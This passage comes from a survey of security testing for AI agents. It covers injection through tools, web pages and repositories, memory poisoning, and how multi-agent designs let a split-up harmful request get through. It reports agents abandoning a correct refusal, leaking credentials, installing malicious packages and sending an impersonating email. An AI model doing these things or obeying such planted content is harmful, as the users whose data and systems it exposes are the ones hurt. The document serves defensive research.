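The parameter attack works without any instruction because the tool has an extra field and the model fills it in. Its high success rate may overstate the danger, since the benchmark's example field is only for the model's name. Models might fill in a password field less often.

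The rates also depend on whether a legitimate tool is available. The parameter attack reached 76.5% when the malicious tool was the only option. The rate fell to 42.5% when a legitimate tool was also available and the malicious tool relied on a self-promoting description to get chosen. For fake user messages, the same change lowered the rate from 45.7% to 32.4%. A test that offers only the malicious tool measures what happens after the agent chooses it, but not how often the agent would choose it.

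The models were vulnerable to very different attacks. GPT-5 obeyed fake user messages 0.3% of the time but followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.9% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 91.8% and 2.6%. Both models are now old, but newer ones could differ just as much.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks new to MCP are more effective than those that already worked through function calling. But they did not test function-calling agents for comparison. A malicious tool could also return a fake user message or a false error to those agents. The benchmark shows how dangerous an untrusted server can be, but not whether the same tools would be safer if connected through function calling. MCP makes it easier for such tools to enter the agent's list of tools. A fairer test would run the same honest and malicious tools through both connections.

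### The same models in six web harnesses

Complete harnesses differ in many more ways than their tool connections. For WebTrap Farm, Wu and colleagues ran each of seven models in each of six web harnesses. Two of the six are versions of Browser Use, one of which reads pages as text and the other as screenshots. These are the average ASRs, with capability failures left out:

| Harness | Direct misuse | Indirect prompt injection | Deceptive design | Overall |
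|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 25.0% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 43.5% | 39.8% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Browser Use (screenshots) | 21.2% | 40.6% | 36.2% | 34.1% |
| Browser Use (text) | 25.9% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 32.8% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 21.8% |
| Agent-E | 8.5% | 25.2% | 23.0% | 20.2% |

Deceptive design covers misleading pop-ups, adverts, preselected options and form fields.

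Agent-E and Skyvern 1.0 look equally safe overall, but Agent-E is much better at resisting direct misuse, and Skyvern 1.0 is much better at resisting injection. Skyvern 2.0 has about five times the injection rate of Skyvern 1.0, so test results for one version of a product may be a poor guide to the next version's security.

Direct misuse rates varied more between models than between harnesses. The models' average rates ranged from 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 57.9% for Qwen3-VL-30B, a spread of 55 points, compared with 35 points between harnesses. Injection rates varied more between harnesses, with a spread of 41 points compared with 10 between models. This is likely because safety training teaches models to refuse openly harmful requests, while the success of an injection depends more on what the harness passes to the model and how.

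GPT-4o had the largest gap between harnesses. It resisted 83.8% of attacks in Agent-E and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0, a difference of 41 points. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the best and worst harness was 17 points. The three models that resisted the most attacks on average, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, also had the three smallest gaps. A more resistant model may therefore make the choice of harness less important, but GPT-5.2's 17-point gap is still large.

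The team's regression gave chi-squared statistics of 331 for the harness, 438 for the model and 300 for their interaction, with larger values meaning stronger evidence of an effect. The interaction has 30 terms, compared with five for the harness and six for the model, so its evidence is weaker per term. It still matters in particular cases, such as Agent-E, where GPT-4o resisted more attacks than Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the best average.

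Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents, Gemini Computer Use and Claude Computer Use. Their overall ASRs were 15.1% and 16.9%, lower than those of all six open harnesses. Each ran only with its own built-in model, so it is unclear from these results how much of the advantage comes from the harness.

### Unsafe actions without attack text

Like SeeAct, the text version of Browser Use fell for WebTrap Farm's traps just as readily without persuasive text as with it. It took the unsafe action on 41.3% of deceptive pages that contained only the trap and 36.3% of those that added persuasive text. The 5-point difference may be chance, but the persuasive text clearly did not help the attacker much.

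Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes detect an attack from its obvious phrases, but a bare form field contains no such warning sign. On a page for choosing university courses, for example, an agent may fill in a credit-card field because it looks like part of the form. A filter that searches pages for injected instructions would miss this, so the harness would have to check whether the user's task requires the card number.

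An agent that fails to detect the end of a task can also repeat it until it abandons a correct refusal. In one run, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a credit-card number at the end. It began with an explicit rule against giving sensitive information and refused to fill in the field. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through and kept resubmitting it. Over several attempts, the model called the field unsafe, then irrelevant, and finally treated it as necessary and entered the number.

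### One model in three general-purpose harnesses

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, three harnesses for general work. Each of their 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary job in three messages and hides an attack in a file, message or other material that the agent uses. The cases cover six phases: configuring the harness, adding extensions, routine work, storing information, taking high-impact actions and recovering from an incident. The team ran every case three times in each of 14 configurations. The table gives the ASR, followed in brackets by the share of runs in which the agent explicitly identified a risk:

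| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% (76.5%) | 37.3% (77.3%) | 65.4% (34.6%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% (92.2%) | 12.6% (99.7%) | 23.8% (61.9%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% (43.2%) | 55.2% (61.0%) | 65.6% (11.7%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% (97.9%) | 26.8% (94.8%) | 14.8% (85.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% (74.0%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.7% (78.9%) | Not tested | Not tested |

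GLM-5.2's attack success rate was more than four times as high in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one case, it released newly replaced credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. An automated judge scored the runs. It agreed with software checks on attack success in 89.7% of a sample, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the 42-point gap between the two harnesses.

However, the harness's design may not explain the whole gap. Bai and colleagues caution that they compared the harnesses as deployed, each with its own prompts, tools and handling of stored information. They also ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and left the other inference settings at the providers' defaults. The models may have reasoned less in OpenClaw, which could account for part of its higher ASRs. Repeating the OpenClaw runs with more thinking would show how much of the difference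 comes from this setting.

Configuration attacks had the highest average ASR in all three harnesses. These attacks alter one setting within a change the user requested. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a search index, and the accompanying file contains instructions to store a secret as plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. The resulting index can work and still be open to attack. In OpenClaw, 59% of all runs completed the user's task but also ended in a successful attack or a lasting compromise.

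Agents often recognised an attack but failed to stop it. GLM-5.2 identified a risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%. The attack therefore succeeded despite the model identifying a risk in at least 46.9% of runs (92.2 + 54.7 − 100). In the recovery cases, agents often found a compromised extension or policy but left it in place.

Agents gave fewer warnings in Hermes than in OpenClaw with all four models tested in both, yet three of the four had a lower attack success rate in Hermes. Warnings are therefore a poor substitute for checking what the agent did. *HarnessSafe* concludes that neither the harness nor the model alone predicts whether an agent will contain an attack.

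### A malicious repository in two coding harnesses

In July 2026, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reported how coding agents handled a project whose documentation pointed to an untrusted source of packages. One package contained code that would collect information from the user's machine. To catch the attack, an agent had to avoid or flag it before installing anything. The study used two versions of the project, which differed only in whether the source was an address on the local machine or an external website.

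| Model | Package source | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Local address | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | External website | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Local address | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | External website | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Opus caught the external version every time in both harnesses, so the reversal between them involves a change of model as well as a change of attack.

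A difference between zero of ten runs and all ten is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the runs all repeat one project, so they are weak evidence about other projects.

In Sonnet's other tests, the safer harness also depended on the attack. Sonnet caught a malicious configuration file in all ten runs with Claude Code and in none with Copilot CLI. When the attacker used package names that resembled real ones, Sonnet caught 37 of 60 attacks in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI.

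### What the model is shown

Comparing harnesses leaves open which of their parts made the difference. Wu and colleagues therefore changed single parts of several web harnesses, with GPT-4o as the model throughout. They used 100 sampled tasks for direct misuse and another 100 for attacks through web pages. The table shows the share of attacks stopped at the affected stage, out of those that reached it:

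| Change | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Agent-E a less detailed prompt for interpreting the user's request | Direct misuse | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Remove warnings about risk from Browser Use's planning prompt | Direct misuse | 73.9% | 43.5% |
| Remove similar warnings from Agent-E's planning prompt | Direct misuse | 92.9% | 69.8% |
| Show Agent-E every element of the page | Web page | 56.9% | 50.7% |
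| Remove the reminder of the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0 | Web page | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Give Agent-E's planner the user's original request | Web page | 19.4% | 43.6% |

Prompts that make the model examine the request or think about risk had large effects. The evidence for filtering the page is weaker. Even if all 100 sampled tasks counted in both conditions, a simple 95% interval for the change from filtering would run from a 20-point fall to an 8-point rise.

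These rates are for single stages, so the effect on the final ASR depends on the later stages. For example, if later stages stopped 70% of the attacks that get past Agent-E's interpretation stage, the less detailed prompt would raise the final ASR from about 7% to 14%.

Comparing complete harnesses can suggest the wrong explanation for a difference in security. Agent-E, which reads pages as text, stopped 79.0% of web attacks at the perception stage, while no harness that reads screenshots stopped more than 16%. But the text version of Browser Use stopped only 18.9%, and its overall attack success rate was almost the same as the screenshot version's. Reading text is therefore not enough by itself, and Agent-E's protection probably comes from selecting the relevant parts of a page.

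The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference made a similar point. The evidence on whether agents use text or screenshots, one or several planning roles, and rules or a model to carry out actions comes only from comparing different harnesses. Controlled tests support the findings on interpretation, risk warnings, filtering and reminders of the goal.

A warning in the prompt tends to help only with the danger it names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that increasingly specific advice to check package sources raised detection of a hidden untrusted source from 0% to 93% across three models in Codex CLI, but detection of a package version with known security flaws stayed at 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already knew about the flaw but seldom looked for it unprompted. It caught the outdated package in two of ten runs without advice to check versions, and in all ten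 with it.

### Knowing where an instruction came from

A model can judge an instruction better if it knows who wrote it, but a harness can lose that information. In Agent-E, one model call may summarise a malicious instruction from a web page as a step in the plan, and the next may treat that step as a trusted order. Giving the planner the user's original request lets it compare the step with that request. In Wu and colleagues' test, this more than doubled the share of attacks stopped at planning.

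The information can also disappear between messages. In some HarnessRisk cases, the agent first recognises a file as untrusted, but then stores its contents without checking after the user refers to the file as approved. Bai and colleagues treat this as a failure to preserve the file's origin. The case is difficult because the agent also has good reason to trust its user. A harness that recorded the file's source could at least ask the user to confirm the change.

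Models apply different standards to different sources. In the repository tests, all nine configurations refused in every run to install a package suggested by an error message, but most accepted an untrusted package source when it appeared in the project's documentation or list of requirements. Testers should therefore place the same malicious request in several channels, because an agent that ignores it in one may obey it in another.

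### A pause before acting

Claude Code paused before running a command, while Copilot CLI ran commands immediately. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* credits this pause, which gave the model time to investigate, for Opus's success with the local package source. In the runs where Opus refused, it had opened the package without installing it and found the code that searched for passwords and keys.

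The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two harnesses also differ in their instructions, and the study did not compare runs with and without the pause in the same harness. The pause was also not enough for Sonnet, which caught the local source in only three of ten Claude Code runs and the external source in none.

Unless an agent checks packages before installing them, a correct warning may come too late. The study also asked the agents to set up projects that required package versions with known flaws. All nine configurations installed these versions in all 270 runs. Opus named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The user can still replace a flawed package before anyone exploits it, but a malicious package may already have run its code during installation. When the user asked for a security review, Sonnet found a malicious package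 in all ten runs, but it had already installed the package.

Software can run the check instead of relying on the model to do it. The study describes a program of about 400 lines that examines package names, sources and versions before Claude Code installs anything. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks it was built for, missing only the error-message attack, which every model had refused. The result is encouraging, but attacks designed to get around the program might succeed more often.

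More hesitation can also stop an agent from doing its job. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, compares the model GLM in two harnesses, ZCode and Inspect, on the same cases. In one group of cases, switching from ZCode to Inspect lowered the rate of failures caused by acting too early from 66% to 29%, but raised the rate of failures to act at all from 1% to 37%. The total failure rate hardly changed, but a security test that counted only harmful actions would make Inspect look much better.

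### Security settings and lost work

Restrictions in the harness depend less on the model's judgement, but some also prevent useful work. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that task performance fell most when the user's task and the attack needed the same ability. Blocking the network stopped the agent from leaking data, but also from fetching files the user had asked for. Nearly all the task checks it failed as a result involved network access, while performance on local coding checks stayed the same. Read-only mode similarly reduced performance because many tasks required the agent to save changes. It added little protection in these tests because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it.

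Narrower restrictions usually balanced security and usefulness better. Allowing only approved commands, limiting which files the agent could change, and limiting which MCP tools it could call all reduced attacks substantially, with almost no loss of useful work. These results come from one model, GLM-5.2, and another model might lose more useful work when restricted.

An agent that cannot use one command to delete a file may still be able to delete it through a script or a different tool. Testers should therefore check both whether the harness blocks the obvious command and whether the agent can cause the forbidden effect another way. They should also check that the restriction is turned on, because almost every read-only mode that the study confirmed was off by default, although most controls on MCP tools were on.

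## Testing agents with memory

Memory poisoning may do no harm until a later session, so a test that ends with the first one can give a badly wrong estimate of the risk. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted the same attacks in two configurations that shared a memory system, Graphiti. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 50.5% of first sessions but only 0.3% of later tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it succeeded in 4.3% of first sessions and 9.3% of later tasks. Luna would have looked like the safer model in a single-session test, although attacks on its agent succeeded far more often in later tasks.

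### Storing, retrieving and acting

For a memory attack to succeed in a later task, the agent must store the malicious content, retrieve it and act on it. The overall success rate is the product of three probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

MemoryDojo measures all three steps. It links AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions and adds malicious text once, to a tool result in the first session. Two of its five memory systems, Graphiti and Mem0, had almost the same overall rate. Graphiti stores sessions and the relations it finds in them as a graph, while Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session.

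| | Graphiti | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 98.4% | 60.8% |
| Retrieved, if stored | 34.0% | 93.3% |
| Acted on, if retrieved | 23.2% | 13.9% |
| Success per later task | 7.8% | 7.9% |

The second row is approximate, because it divides a rate per task by a rate per run.

The two systems need different fixes. Graphiti stores nearly everything, so checking what enters memory would help it most. If it stored malicious text only as often as Mem0 does, its overall rate would fall to about 4.8%. Mem0 retrieves nearly all the malicious text it stores, and reducing that share to Graphiti's level would lower its rate to about 2.9%. If Graphiti's developers upgraded its retrieval to be as thorough as Mem0's and changed nothing else, its rate would rise to about 21%.

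Testers cannot tell from the failure rate per task how many users an attack would affect. At least one later task went wrong in 24.7% of Graphiti runs and 14.5% of Mem0 runs, so Mem0's failures were concentrated in fewer runs. If tasks failed independently, a 7.8% failure rate per task would mean at least one failure in about 42% of runs. Testers should report the rates per task and per run instead of calculating one from the other.

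### A test with two sessions and four controls

A memory test needs at least two sessions:

1. **Plant.** Let the agent meet the malicious content during an ordinary task and write its own memory. Then check whether it saved the content, including in reworded form.
2. **Start a clean session.** Empty the context and block access to the original source, so that the agent can reach the content only through memory.
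3. **Trigger.** Give the agent an honest task that neither repeats the instruction nor authorises the harmful action. Log what the agent retrieves and check what it actually does.
4. **Run the controls.** Repeat the test with one link of the chain removed at a time.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and reports that malicious memory records from tools or other agents corrupted more answers than those from the user.

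*HarnessSafe* applies this approach to 328 cases in seven harnesses. It covers seven kinds of "persistent carrier", a place or route through which malicious influence can survive: memory, skills, tools, memories turned into skills, work delegated to subagents, session summaries and shared files. The controls ran in one configuration, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 279 cases that gave a valid result in every condition.

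| Link removed | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 25.8% |
| Malicious content in the source | 1 | 0.4% |
| Storage | 7 | 2.5% |
| Stored content, just before the trigger | 5 | 1.8% |
| The triggering task | 0 | 0.0% |

These drops are much too large to be chance and are good evidence that the attacks worked through the stored content. The clean-source control also shows that the scoring rarely raised false alarms, since its one success came from a local marker and not from malicious content. Disabling memory, as in AgentFence's ablation, shows how much risk memory adds but not which link to repair.

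Testing the controls is informative only on a vulnerable configuration. Attacks on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only four of 316 cases, which leaves little for a control to reduce. Nobody has yet shown that the same controls give the same result in the other six harnesses.

### Similar success rates, different stopping points

HarnessSafe also records how far each attack got. OpenCode with Qwen 3.7 Plus and Hermes with Kimi K3 had similar attack success rates, 10.08% and 10.81%, but failed attacks tended to get further on Hermes. More of them stopped after the content had influenced the agent or after an unsuccessful attempt to do harm, while on OpenCode more stopped when the agent had only seen the content. The two setups again used different models as well as different harnesses.

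Four models in the same harness, Claude Code, give a clearer picture:

| Furthest point reached | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence on the agent | 39.6% | 27.8% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Influence, but no reuse in the later task | 13.0% | 3.8% | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| Reuse in the later task, but no harmful attempt | 45.6% | 64.4% | 24.3% | 33.7% |
| Failed harmful attempt | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
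| Successful attack | 1.3% | 2.8% | 54.3% | 53.4% |

MiniMax and Kimi have almost the same attack success rate, but more of the failed attacks on MiniMax stopped before the later task. Only 2.8% of attacks on Opus succeeded, but in another 64.4% the agent carried the malicious content into the later task and read it, so these attacks failed only at the last step. If the user switched to a weaker model and kept the same memory, the malicious content would still be there.

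The harness also affects the attack success rate. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it was 4.0% in Codex CLI, 5.2% in OpenClaw and 16.9% in Claude Code. Each case ran only once, and many cases are variants of the same 79 designs, so the small gap between Codex CLI and OpenClaw could easily be chance.

### Planting against triggering

Some agents are hard to poison but readily follow malicious instructions once poisoned, and tests can measure resistance at each stage separately. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates attacks along with the files and web applications they need. Its planting cases start with a clean agent and test whether outside content can get into the agent's instruction files, memory or skills. Its triggering cases start with malicious text already in place and test whether the agent acts on it.

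Against OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20.1% of the generated planting cases succeeded, compared with 46.1% of the triggering cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent is more vulnerable to its own stored state than to outside content. Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up, because a triggering case puts the text where the harness loads it automatically, whereas a planting case can fail because the agent never reads the malicious page.

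The team then built a fixed benchmark from the successful cases, and there the gap was small and inconsistent. These are average ASRs over the models tested in each harness:

| Harness | Planting | Triggering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Codex | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 21.7% |

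The last two rows cover one model each and fewer kinds of file, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

Multiplying the two columns would not give the success rate of a complete attack, because the planting and triggering cases are separate. The text in a triggering case comes from the attack generator, not from what an agent saved after being attacked. A complete test has to use the text the agent saved during planting in the triggering step.

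The benchmark helps developers decide which files to protect. Planting text worked most often in the file describing the agent's persona, with an average attack success rate of 42.7%. Triggering worked most often from the file of standing instructions, at 50.9%.

### From empty memories to realistic ones

Early research showed that memory attacks could work under favourable conditions. *AgentPoison* (2024) introduced an optimised trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve poisoned records whenever it appears in a request. The attacker needed direct access to the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) removed that requirement with an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user's requests lead the agent to write the malicious records itself. MINJA stored them over 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal over 70% of the time on most datasets.

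Those tests used memories with few legitimate records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent with a fuller memory. The attacker tried to make questions about one patient return another patient's data. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

| Existing records | Attack requests | Records retrieved per question | "Injection success" | ASR |
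|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 62% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26% | 6% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 38% |

Only two of the six existing records concerned the targeted patient, but they competed with the malicious ones for the three retrieval slots. Doubling the number of attack requests did not help the attacker, but letting the agent retrieve more records did, because that made room for less similar ones. In the last row, the agent could retrieve ten records from a memory that apparently held only ten, so the malicious ones were certain to be retrieved.

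The paper seems to use "injection success" for both storing and retrieving. If it means retrieval for this model, the legitimate records also protected the agent at the last step, because the ASR was 62% with the empty memory and 38% with the fuller one, even though the malicious content was always present. However, the evidence is thin because the test used one pair of patients and 50 attack wordings. Some runs also appear to be missing, since exactly 50 runs can't produce a rate of 6.67%.

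Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in real systems with millions of records. Whether it is harder depends on what the records are about. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested an agent whose memory held 100 legitimate records and ten malicious ones disguised as successful past work. Over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%) were malicious, although malicious records made up only 9% of its memory.

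The malicious records did so well partly because the attacker wrote them to resemble common requests. The agent also took the top three results from each of two searches, one for matching words and one for similar meaning, so a malicious record needed to rank in the top three of only one. A large memory therefore offers little protection if few of its legitimate records closely match the user's request.

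MemoryGraft's 48% is the share of retrieved records that were malicious, not an attack success rate. Srivastava and He did not measure whether the agent then did anything unsafe. The number of affected requests is also unclear. Each request retrieved at most six records, so the 23 malicious ones could have affected anywhere from four to all 12 requests.

Another early attack was unrealistic because, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent.

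### A full memory can reverse the ranking

MemoryDojo tests the same question on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues ran 31 sequences of mixed office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, first with the agent's memory empty and then with about 48 earlier conversations loaded into it.

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty start | Retrieved, full start | Success per later task, empty start | Success per later task, full start |
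|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the malicious text, but it made retrieval much rarer. Letta went from the most vulnerable system to the only one with no successful attacks. It keeps a small core memory that is always in the agent's context, and the team suggests that existing records affect what Letta promotes to that memory. When Letta started with an empty memory, the attack success rate stayed near 15% even more than 30 sessions after the malicious text was planted, while the rates for the other systems fell.

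With a full memory, attacks on Memora succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least one succeeded in 45.2% of runs.

### What retrieval returns

These differences are partly explained by the form in which each system returns its memories. A-MEM can return the attacker's wording because it searches notes that can contain much of the original session. Memora can too, because it can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the full session it came from. Graphiti also stores the session but returns short facts about relations. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the malicious text exactly, but the facts it returned did not include it.

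Graphiti had the lowest attack success rate per later task with all four models tested on tasks from a single domain. With GPT-5.6-Luna, agents using Graphiti also completed the most ordinary tasks, about 80%, so the low attack success rate is unlikely to be due to the agents being less capable. However, the memory systems retrieved different amounts of text, and the study did not test the form of the memories separately.

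Securing this step can make memory less useful. After the full-memory runs, A-MEM and Memora answered 77% and 75% of questions about the earlier conversations, compared with 64–70% for the other three, but they had also retrieved malicious text most often. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly describes how storing and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

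Tuning the attack to each memory system also changed the comparison. On single-domain tasks with Luna, the attack's success rate per later task rose from 15.3% to 46.3% for Letta, from 7.9% to 21.0% for Mem0 and from 7.8% to 9.3% for Graphiti. Letta went from the third-highest rate of the five to the highest, and Graphiti and Mem0 were no longer nearly tied. Most of Letta's increase came from the last step, where its agents acted on 64% of the malicious memories they retrieved, up from 24%.

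### Testing a memory filter

A filter can check records before the agent stores them, but it has to let honest ones through. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested one that gives each new record a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records it checked, including honest ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. Every accepted record had the maximum score, so a second trust check at retrieval would have removed none of them.

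Srivastava and He propose, but did not test, a defense in which the agent cryptographically signs each record of its own successful work and ignores unsigned records. This should stop MemoryGraft, in which the attacker supplies ready-made records, but it might not stop MINJA, in which the agent writes the malicious record itself and could sign it.

A test should include honest tasks that depend on earlier sessions, to catch a filter that blocks honest records too, as the one with GPT-4o-mini did.

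## Testing multi-agent systems

Dividing a task among agents can make a harmful request harder to recognise, because each agent may see only part of it. It also gives attackers new routes, since the agents read and act on each other's messages. But each extra agent could also refuse the request. Testers can find out whether the added risks outweigh this benefit by running the same tasks with one agent and with several, keeping the model and the overall set of tools the same.

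### One agent or several: 13 designs

Hagag and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. Their only attacker is a malicious user, so the results cover direct misuse but not injection or memory poisoning. They adapted three single-agent benchmarks: BrowserART, with 100 harmful tasks in a web browser; RedCode-Gen, with 160 requests for malicious code; and OS-Harm, with 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. They kept the tasks and scoring rules the same and varied the agents' roles, the topology and what each agent could see. They tested six models in the browser, three on the desktop and two on code.

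In a star topology, an orchestrator sends instructions to the other agents, which cannot message each other. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other, and no agent coordinates the rest. When there are four browser specialists, each can perform only one type of action: clicking, filling in fields, scrolling or opening pages.

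The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in nine of the 13 designs, along with its success at honest tasks. The other four designs vary what the agents can see.

| Design | Browser: harmful | Browser: honest | Code: harmful | Code: honest | Desktop: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general plan | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
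| The same, detailed plan | 5.0% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| The same, one action at a time | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
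| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

The largest differences are well beyond chance. Two browser specialists raised harmful completion by 28 points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 39 by the simple formula for independent runs. The reversal between star and chain is also unlikely to be due to chance. With four specialists, the star's rate was 15 points higher than the chain's in the browser (3 to 27) and 25 points lower on code (15 to 35). A tester who used only one of these environments would have recommended the wrong topology for the other.

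The mesh's 7% in the browser is too close to the single agent's 10% to show that a mesh is safer. Hagag and colleagues also point out that harmful completion on code fell from 25.6% to 17.5% as they added specialists, unlike in the browser. That fall could be due to chance, and so could the differences between the three browser rates.

The desktop results are even weaker evidence. With only 44 tasks, the rates of 4.5% and 9.1% represent two and four cases, and the chain's 15.9% represents seven. GPT-4o completed only one of 50 ordinary desktop tasks as a single agent and none in the other designs, so some of its low rates there may reflect an inability to use the desktop.

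### Capability tests give no warning

In the browser, the star designs with specialists completed harmful tasks roughly three times as often as the single agent. They completed 40 or 41 of the 42 honest tasks and the single agent completed 39, a difference too small to be reliable. A developer who measured only capability would therefore have missed the increase in vulnerability.

On coding tasks, specialist agents arranged in a star completed fewer benign tasks than the single agent but more harmful ones, so greater capability cannot explain why they completed harmful tasks at a higher rate.

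### Why a divided request gets through

One of the browser tasks asks for an email that impersonates a vendor to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o refused this task when it ran as a single agent. In the star architecture with four specialists, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and text, and another to click "Send". None of the agents refused, and the email went out.

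In a star, the harness starts each specialist with a fresh context containing only the orchestrator's instruction. Unless the orchestrator copies the user's request into that instruction, the specialist never sees it, so a step such as filling in a subject line looks harmless. Agents in a mesh can see the whole goal, so each has a chance to recognise the harm. In the browser, GPT-4o refused 78% of harmful tasks at the planning stage in a mesh and 45% in a star.

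Missing context cannot fully explain the lower refusal rate with specialists, because the orchestrator also reads the full request. At the planning stage, it refused 82–94% of harmful browser tasks when it had one executor, but 40–45% when it had specialists. The single agent refused 75%. Managing specialists seems to have made the same model more likely to begin a harmful task. This may be because the orchestrator is prompted to choose a specialist and name the exact page element to use, which draws attention to the mechanics of the task.

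Seeing the whole goal was not enough to make agents reliably refuse harmful coding tasks either. Planning refusals fell from 84.4% for the single agent to 33.1% in the mesh and 8.1% in the chain. The chain runs from design to coding, review and testing, like an ordinary software project. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this order makes a harmful request look like a legitimate specification to the later agents.

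### Letting agents see more

If specialists comply because they lack context, showing them more should make them refuse more often. Hagag and colleagues tested this by giving agents access to their own earlier reasoning, or to everything that all the agents had done and thought during the task. These are the rates of harmful completion for GPT-4o with four specialists:

| Environment and topology | Private | Own reasoning | Fully shared |
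|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Code, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Code, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

None of the changes from private to shared memory is clearly larger than chance would produce. Neither is the biggest change among the other models, a rise from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B in the browser star. The tests therefore do not show that shared memory makes a team safer or more dangerous.

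In the browser star, refusals after delegation stayed at 2% even when the specialists could see the full history, which is some evidence against the missing-context explanation. The specialists may have overlooked the goal in a long history, or they may have treated the orchestrator's instruction as already decided. In the browser mesh, sharing the history raised success on benign tasks from 34 to 41 of 42, while harmful completion stayed about the same.

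### Stronger models and unfinished harm

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. The table gives harmful completion in the browser:

| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
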